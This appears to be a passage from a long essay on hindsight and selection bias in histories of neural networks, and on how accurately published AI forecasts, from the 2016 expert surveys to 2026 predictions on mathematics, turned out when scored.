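Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, tells the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. He admits to "some hostility" and says he and Minsky thought researchers were wasting money and effort on misleading applications. But he blames AI's culture for the way people read *Perceptrons*. Researchers wanted to know whether a mechanism was good or bad in general, so they took a study of what perceptrons could and could not do as a rejection of perceptrons altogether.

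Papert also attributes the revival of neural networks to culture, citing public excitement about supercomputers, the growing prestige of biology, and a turn away from the "hard-edged rationalism" of earlier decades. He rejects the idea that faster computers and new training methods caused the revival.

Yuxi Liu's later essay on the perceptron controversy gives nearly the opposite explanation. Liu argues that the first wave ended because researchers could not scale their networks, and that the second began because backpropagation let them. In this account, Minsky and Papert's real mistake was a general belief that neural networks would not scale. Good evidence for this reading comes from Papert, who wrote in 1988 that networks "scale very badly" and that the new theories might be "built on quicksand" because researchers had tested them only on toy problems.

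Liu explains the revival better. Even if the computers of 1970 could have run the new examples, as Papert argued, researchers still lacked an effective way to train the middle layers. Olazaran better explains why so few people were looking for one in the 1970s and why Werbos got so little encouragement when he proposed one.

### Knowing how it ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes how likely people think it was. He gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told one group nothing about the outcome, and told each of four other groups that a different ending had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

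Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who thought it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. In further experiments, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still gave the reported outcome too high a chance.

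Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar effect in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. Most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

Readers of *Perceptrons* were in much the same position as Fischhoff's groups. Readers in 1975, who knew that neural networks had stalled, could easily mistake an intuitive judgement for a proof, while readers in 1990, who knew that backpropagation worked, could see the same sentence as an obvious blunder. Both readings made the obstacle seem more absolute than *Perceptrons* had presented it, and its removal more dramatic.

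The memory experiment is a reason to distrust unwritten lists of past barriers, such as Amodei's, because people may honestly misremember how firmly critics stated them. The same caution applies to sceptics who recall always knowing that a project would fail.

### Prizes, textbooks and missing failures

A history that selects successes by prizes depends on when it is written. The Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, went to Minsky in 1969, to John McCarthy in 1971, and to Newell and Simon in 1975. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as these four, but he never received the award. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the award for 2018. A history of AI based on Turing Award winners would therefore have included little about neural networks in 1976, but would have presented them as a major success by 2019.

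Textbooks changed in a similar way. By the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks. In 1994 a professor at Manchester University told a student interviewer that they were the most recent of the field's few "islands of success". The student, who later wrote the Communications of the ACM column, was startled to reread this after learning that neural networks dated from the field's earliest days. A new textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which soon became the standard, gave neural networks one chapter out of 27. Olazaran quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who observed that scientists rewrite their textbooks after each revolution, which makes the past appear to lead straight to the present.

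Survivorship bias affects the most popular story about deep learning, in which a few researchers persisted through decades of neglect and were finally proved right. Their persistence is weak evidence of foresight unless one also counts persistent people whose ideas failed. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks and "artificial life". The last included simulations such as Tom Ray's Tierra, in which self-copying programs mutated and competed for computer time. Artificial life later faded as a discipline. Anyone testing in 1996 whether persistence leads to success would have had to follow supporters of artificial life as well as neural network researchers such as Hinton.

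Failures are also easy to miss because researchers often do not publish them. In his 2011 interviews, Minsky recorded a story about this called "Why we should publish failures in AI research". The best evidence comes from outside AI. In 2014 Annie Franco and colleagues followed social science experiments that had all gone through one American programme, so they knew the total number. Researchers had written up nearly all the studies with strong results, but just over a third of those that found no effect.

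A similar study of neural networks would need a list of everything that laboratories had tried. Without one, new ideas appear to succeed more often than they do. Obstacles can also seem to have lasted less time than they did, because their duration is measured from when someone described them in print, which may be years after people first failed to overcome them. Olazaran found much of the early history "deeply buried" and had to recover it through interviews.

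### The sceptics' favourite quotations

People who think AI researchers have always promised too much also select their evidence. Their most famous example is the "three to eight years" prediction that Brad Darrach attributed to Minsky in *Life* magazine in 1970.

Muehlhauser gives several reasons to believe Minsky's denial. Minsky objected as soon as he saw the quotation in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article contained many quotations that were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months at a time, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

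But Minsky's later account of his own caution is not fully reliable either. He said in the 1990s that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing it dates from 1981. Sceptics do not need the disputed prediction, since Minsky's genuine 1967 prediction of "within a generation" was bold enough.

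Simon did predict in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work, controlling earth-moving machines, some problem solving, and face-to-face services.

This reading is slightly too generous. People can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Simon separated what machines could do "technologically" from what people would do "economically". The context therefore makes his forecast about employment much more moderate, but it doesn't weaken his forecast about capability, which was wrong.

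Famous quotations are also weak evidence of what most researchers thought. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. Larger collections of forecasts can be unrepresentative too. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

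### Hinton and the radiologists

Marcus opened his 2022 essay with Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which Hinton gave at a Toronto conference in autumn 2016. Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Marcus quotes the five years but leaves out the ten. The omission mattered because in 2022 the five-year deadline had passed but the ten-year deadline was still four years away.

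Hinton made one claim about accuracy and another about jobs. The claim about accuracy came true early for some kinds of image. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported that their system was better at detecting breast cancer than each of six radiologists who read the same 500 mammograms. The test was done in a laboratory on old images, and hospitals have had to find out separately whether such systems help patients.

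A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women gives much stronger evidence. For half the women, AI software rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although chance could explain the difference.

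The trial shows that radiologists do better with AI than without it. It did not test the software alone, since a radiologist still examined every image, and it covered only one of the many kinds of image radiologists read. By the end of Hinton's ten years, in late 2026, his claim about accuracy was right for some tasks but unproven for radiology as a whole.

His advice about training was wrong. In *Works in Progress* magazine, Deena Mousa reported that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was 48% higher than in 2015. She cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Demand for radiologists could still fall, since AI reduced the work of reading images by 44% in the Swedish trial's interim results. That depends partly on how many more scans doctors order as reading them gets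 cheaper.

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That is a selective reading of his own words, because his advice was about jobs. Sceptics select only the claim about jobs when they cite the shortage of radiologists as proof that the technology failed.

### Did the abandoned methods get a fair test?

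A history can also be unfair to methods that researchers gave up. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that AI research lost much of its variety in two steps. After the disappointments of the 1980s, the American government pushed the field towards benchmarks, which mostly reward accurate predictions. From 2012, deep learning crowded out other approaches because it gained the most from large datasets and faster computers. Koch and Peterson accept that this narrow focus produced remarkable progress.

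It may also have made some abandoned methods look worse than they were. A benchmark that measures only accuracy doesn't show whether a method needs less computation or is easier to explain. And once most researchers have left a method, few people try it again on newer computers, so its old scores are rarely updated. This happened to neural networks in the 1970s. More recently, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues re-tested recommendation systems and found that simple older methods often beat the neural ones that had supposedly replaced them.

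Other methods lost in a fair comparison. The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest classified the same photographs as the neural network and made far more errors. Programs that relied on hand-written knowledge of language had been developed for decades. According to Communications of the ACM, statistical methods had replaced them in sentence analysis by about 1992, long before deep learning took over. Koch and Peterson can show that researchers stopped exploring alternatives, but determining whether a particular alternative deserved more study would require a new comparison.

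The focus on benchmarks also affects which obstacles enter the record. When an obstacle has a benchmark, many researchers work on it, and the date when a machine passes is public. Koch and Peterson argue that the same focus has hindered progress on other long-standing problems, such as explaining why a network gave a particular answer. That problem has no generally accepted score. A history organized around beaten benchmarks will therefore include many obstacles that were overcome and few that nobody knows how to measure.

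## How accurate were forecasts recorded in advance?

Someone who publishes a prediction with a deadline and a test cannot quietly revise it later to fit what happened. If a group publishes all its predictions in one list, readers can count the failures as well as the successes. Several such lists about AI are now old enough to score. Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and language, and often expected robots, business deals and government decisions too soon. They overestimated some of AI's economic effects and underestimated others.

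### How to score a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the forecast was neither simply right nor simply wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 60% and 10% to two events that don't. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.14. A perfect score is 0. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

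Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

The second part of that formula, q(1 − q), depends only on the question. Anyone can score close to zero by giving low probabilities to events that almost never happen, so Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

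### The experts of 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and received 352 replies. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory would need no more than a year to build a system that could do it.

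Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023 and judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible. The experts had expected about nine by then. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have been 0.27 if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if 1.5 times closer, so they had the overall pace about right.

The score is weaker evidence of whether the experts knew which tasks would come first, because someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen could have scored the same 0.21 by giving each one 31%. Levermore's method was slightly harsh on the experts because it usually rounded their probabilities down. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the experts knew something about the order, but this was a single random shuffle. By Levermore's assessment, text generation and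 programming came sooner than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics came later.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the year machines achieved each task, as three judges decided in 2023. The table adds two mathematical tasks that machines have mastered since.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Year achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Win at professional poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
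| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 or 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a good history essay for high school | 2023 | 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2026 at the latest |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2026 at the latest |

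Only eight of the 32 median dates had passed when Levermore wrote, but 28 have passed by the end of 2026. By Alexander's dates, eight of those 28 tasks arrived on time or early, and eight arrived late or were overdue in 2023. The other 12 had median dates between 2023 and 2026. If the experts were well calibrated, about half of those 12 should have arrived on time. Translating and reading aloud as well as a person are strong candidates, while running a 5-kilometre race and assembling any Lego set depend on robots.

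Such a count treats an error of 40 years the same as an error of one, which matters for the two mathematical tasks. The Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI released more than 700 papers of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The 2016 experts had given theorem proving a 10% chance by 2026, so this outcome fell at the early end of their range. They had given the Putnam contest a 10% chance by 2031. A laboratory that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could surely do well in a contest for undergraduates, so that task was achieved before their range began. However, the theorem task also required a machine to propose theorems worth proving, which is harder to judge.

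### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 experts, most of them new. This time the experts did badly. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI could do before the experts' median date, and none that it learned to do on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and the judges decided it could do five more of the tasks. The experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

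Experts in 2022 predicted future dates for tasks that machines had already done. An AI called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median expert expected this to happen in 2027. The experts in 2016 had predicted the poker milestone correctly.

Alexander's explanation is that people with no firm view give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten for a task of medium difficulty, whenever they are asked. If AI achieves the task seven years after the first forecast, that answer looks prescient from someone who gave it at the start but foolish from someone who gave it just before the achievement. The data partly fit this explanation, since the typical median date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years if the experts had only been repeating the same number of years.

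The experts' answers also changed with the wording of the question. In 2016 their median date was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation. Levermore found a similar effect for single tasks. When asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to compose a top-forty song, experts said in ten years, but when asked for the chance within ten years, they said 27.5%. The good score from 2016 therefore depends partly on the year and wording of the questions.

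### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created, consists of problems from mathematics contests. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and resistance to adversarial examples. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark.

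| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resistance to adversarial examples | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts were already too optimistic. Deadlines can exaggerate such errors. Google published the 50.3% MATH result on the day of the deadline, and if it had published a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate. Progress against adversarial examples was slower than the forecasters expected.

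Some forecasts were more accurate a year later. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several groups' forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus had both registered forecasts in July 2022, and both did well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

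Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the forecasts. Steinhardt correctly expected larger models to bring most of the gain on MMLU. For MATH, Steinhardt listed most of the right sources of improvement but forgot that newer models would train on more data. This record is better than that of the 2015 forecasts in *Nature*, but Steinhardt was looking only a year ahead, and most of the methods already existed.

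Later writers have sometimes repeated only the first year's lesson, even though the forecasts were recorded to prevent such selective recall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023 and experts underestimated it even more. But Steinhardt ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters that year and found the Metaculus forecasts well calibrated.

### Experts and superforecasters

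Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world affairs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together in a tournament about threats to humanity, with 169 participants and 172 questions. When the institute checked the results, 38 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes in AI.

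| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives a 2.3% chance to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution about technology cannot explain their low forecasts for AI. The experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

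The institute also compared the tournament's forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

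### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would be able to do a year later. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
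| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were good overall, with small errors on two benchmarks, moderate errors on two others and a large error on Cybench. Some forecasters who predicted low Cybench scores thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might reveal a dangerous ability.

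While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Of the ranked participants, 138 answered before it and 275 after, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The accurate median of 40% therefore comes mainly from people who already knew about the biggest jump of the period. The early group badly underestimated progress, as Hypermind's forecasters had on MATH.

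The participants were not typical of AI researchers or the public. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, for instance in human extinction. Still, those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

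The survey participants did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion. Participants also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

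Participants also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Their Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill.

### The State of AI Report

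The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. It has graded 69 predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial successes and 23 as misses. That is 48% fully right, or 57% with half credit for partial successes.

They sorted 57 of the older predictions by topic in July 2026. The table combines some of their categories.

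| Topic | Predictions | Hits | Partial | Misses | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Business (companies and products, hardware, investment) | 22 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 57% |
| Government (policy, geopolitics) | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 55% |
| Safety, biology and media | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 67% |

There are too few forecasts to show that research is easier to predict than business or politics. If one research hit had been a miss, the score for research would have fallen to 56%. The differences within business are larger. Forecasts scored 75% on products and company behaviour, but 44% on hardware and 38% on investment, which included predictions of takeovers and mergers that never happened.

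They attribute most of their misses to timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, and they recorded a miss a year later. By 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training one model within a year, which was also too early. But in one recent miss, they expected investment in humanoid robots to decline, and it roughly doubled to $3 billion.

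The authors grade their own predictions, and they can be generous in what they call a "partial". In the latest round, they counted two hits, five partials and three misses. They publish a reason for each verdict and leave the original wording alone, so readers can check the grades. The lack of probabilities is a bigger limitation, because without them nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether a 48% success rate is good. That rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening and poor if each had an 80% chance.

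### Grading Aschenbrenner

The predictions in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay are easier to check than most bold predictions because they include numbers. He expected the computing power of the largest training cluster to grow by a factor of about 3.2 each year, global AI investment to double every year, and leading companies' AI revenue to double every six months.

An audit posted on LessWrong in June 2025 found that investment, chip production and electricity use were close to his forecasts. His trend implied about $300 billion of investment in 2025, and four American companies alone planned to spend about $320 billion, although some of that was not for AI. The largest known training runs used 100,000 to 150,000 top-end chips, fewer than the 300,000 he had forecast for that point. Revenue had passed the first level he predicted, $10 billion a year by early 2025, but seemed to be growing more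 slowly than he expected.

The audit also found his estimate of progress in methods plausible, but this part of the audit is weak because it relied on claims in the papers that announced new optimizers. It credited those optimizers with making training at least 1.5 times as efficient, while the Stanford team's re-tests later that year found smaller gains. Relying on exaggerated claims makes a forecast of fast progress look more accurate than it was.

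In March 2026 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum had Claude grade the essay again. Claude called revenue the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that the deadline had not yet arrived and that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad. In a scorecard, another user judged Aschenbrenner wrong to predict that openly available models would fall far behind, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders.

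By these gradings, Aschenbrenner overestimated AI revenue, and the AI Digest participants underestimated it. AI revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, so even a forecast that was too low could have predicted very fast growth. Aschenbrenner's most important forecast, that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, has not yet been resolved.

### Mathematics again

The largest recent errors were in forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters whether AI would solve one or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low probabilities argued that such problems need deep new concepts,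 which current language models could not produce.

A year later OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A stronger result on the same equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on a single day in November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In November 2025, the median date for the Riemann hypothesis among 21 forecasters on Metaculus was December 2059. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that one week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035.

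Yet forecasters who gave a low chance for 2027 will probably score well even if AI solves a problem by then, because the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in December 2026 that the Clay Institute had not decided whether a proof found largely by AI qualifies for the prize.

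### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasts for language and mathematics benchmarks have clearly tended to underestimate the speed of progress. A more recent example is the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected the time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

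The pattern does not hold for AI in general. A comment on *personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* cites an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred. The 2016 experts were too optimistic about robots and games, and the AI Digest participants overestimated the score for repairing software. But the forecasts that deep learning would hit a wall were too pessimistic about the field as a whole.

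One likely reason for the difference is that a single published result can sharply raise a benchmark record, as happened with MATH in June 2022. A merger or a new law needs many people to agree, and a robot must work with real objects. Investment can also grow before results arrive, which may be why funding for humanoid robots kept rising while household robots came later than experts had predicted.

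### The selection that remains

Dating forecasts guards against selective memory, but the people who make them may not be representative. Only 21% of the experts Grace contacted replied in 2016, and 17% in 2022. AI Digest's participants mostly followed a publication about fast AI progress. Steinhardt suspected that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right than those who give opinions in conversation, so good results from registered forecasts may not apply to experts in general.

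Organisers also choose the questions. AI Digest concentrated on benchmarks related to AI research because its survey was meant to track the view that AI will soon speed up its own development. Researchers usually want a benchmark that current models fail but later ones might pass, since a test that stays at zero for decades is useless for comparing models. On a benchmark where the best score is 2%, progress can surprise people much more by being fast than by being slow. Companies also work hard to raise their scores on famous benchmarks. Popular benchmarks therefore make progress look faster than it would across everything people want machines to do. For example, nobody in these contests had to predict progress on the video editor's work that Patel described, which has no score.

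The surprises are not independent either. Progress on MATH, MMLU, the reading test and the Mathematical Olympiad all depends on language models, so underestimating language models can make all four forecasts wrong. The four surprises are therefore closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to four.

It is also unclear how well accuracy on short-range questions predicts accuracy on long-range ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular contests on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that the most accurate forecasters' predictions can be given more weight. The 2022 tournament offers little support for doing this with long-range questions, because the participants who were most accurate on its 38 resolved questions held much the same range of views about this century's risks as the least accurate.

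## How can the record be counted without choosing the winners?

Anyone who knows how the history of neural networks turned out can find examples for either side. A fair count must include every item on a list of obstacles that nobody chose for their outcomes. Gary Marcus's ten limits of deep learning, published at the start of 2018, are a good test case. If "removed" means that a limit no longer affects ordinary work, researchers had removed two of them and reduced six by late 2026. The other two remained. Under other reasonable definitions, the number of successes ranges from zero to eight.

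### A counting procedure

1. Choose the source list before checking any outcomes. It could be every limit named in one paper, or a random sample from a large collection of papers. The rule should be clear enough for someone else to apply it and get the same list.
2. Include every item. If a statement is too vague to grade, report it as ungradable instead of dropping it.
3. Date each statement from its earliest publication. If a later author added a clear test, record both dates, as with the 1988 argument about recombining words and the 2017 SCAN test.
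4. Write down in advance what will count as removal, ideally with a test and a pass mark.
5. Keep the obstacles that are still open, and record how long each has lasted so far.
6. Give the same evidence to graders who expect fast progress and to graders who don't. Have them work separately, and publish their disagreements along with the total.

The first step is the easiest to cheat on. Someone could try five lists and report only the most flattering one, which would be selecting lists instead of obstacles. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering their trials before they start. Registration would help with obstacles that people state from now on, but anyone choosing a list from 2018 already has some idea of what happened next. The procedure also can't recover obstacles that nobody wrote down, which was Patel's objection to Amodei.

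### What selection does to evidence

Suppose that researchers have stated 20 obstacles, and that each one falls or stands independently of the others. An optimist thinks each had an 80% chance of falling within five years, and a sceptic thinks each had a 30% chance. Someone draws five of the 20 by lot, and all five turn out to have fallen in time. On the optimist's view, the probability of this result was 0.8⁵, or 0.328. On the sceptic's view, it was 0.3⁵, or 0.00243. The draw therefore favours the optimist by

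0.328 / 0.00243 = (0.8 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 135 to 1.

Now suppose that an essayist looks through all 20 cases and presents five that fell. The essayist can do this whenever at least five fell, so the examples tell a reader only that the total was five or more. On the optimist's view, that was practically certain. On the sceptic's view, the probability that exactly k of the 20 fell is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²⁰⁻ᵏ,

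where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k obstacles from 20. Adding up the results for k = 0 to 4 gives 0.001 + 0.007 + 0.028 + 0.072 + 0.130 = 0.238. The probability of at least five is therefore 0.762, and the essay favours the optimist by only 1/0.762, or about 1.3 to 1. A reader who began undecided should be 99% sure of the optimist's view after the random draw, but only 57% sure after the essay.

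Selection weakens the sceptics' evidence in the same way. If five obstacles chosen at random all lasted more than five years, the evidence would favour the sceptic by (0.7/0.2)⁵, or 525 to 1. That would fall to only 2.7 to 1 if the essayist had picked the five because they lasted, since even on the optimist's view there was a 37% chance that at least five of the 20 would last that long.

Publishing the total solves the problem. The essayist could have written the same essay whether 12 of the 20 fell or 10, but the full record favours the optimist by about 6 to 1 if 12 fell and the sceptic by about 15 to 1 if 10 fell.

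Real obstacles don't fall independently, though, so even a complete count is weaker evidence than these ratios suggest.

### Obstacles that have not fallen yet

Leaving out open cases makes obstacles look short-lived. Suppose four of ten obstacles were solved after 2, 3, 4 and 6 years, and the other six are still open after 5, 8, 10, 12, 13 and 37 years. (The 13 and 37 are the real ages of adversarial examples and catastrophic forgetting, and the other numbers are invented.) The four solved obstacles lasted 3.75 years on average, but all six open ones have already lasted longer than that.

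Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Each time an obstacle falls, the method works out what share of those still under observation survived that moment, and multiplies the shares together:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all the times up to t at which something fell.

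Here nᵢ is the number of obstacles still under observation just before time i, and dᵢ is the number that fell at that time.

| Years since stated | Under observation | Fell | Share surviving | Estimate still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |

The number of obstacles under observation drops from eight to six between the last two rows. One fell in year 4. Another is only five years old, so nobody knows whether it will last six years. It leaves the calculation at year 5 but still counts as a survivor in the first three rows. No obstacle falls after year 6, so the estimate stays at 58%, and we can't tell from the data when half of the obstacles will have fallen.

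The ten obstacles have lasted a combined 100 years, and four have been overcome, or one for every 25 years. If obstacles were overcome at a constant rate, 25 years would be their average duration. The rate clearly wasn't constant in this set, because all four were overcome within six years.

Ten obstacles is also a very small sample. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a 95% range of about 27% to 90% around the 58%. The method also assumes that obstacles which drop out of view early are like those that people follow for longer, which is false if researchers lose interest in the hard ones.

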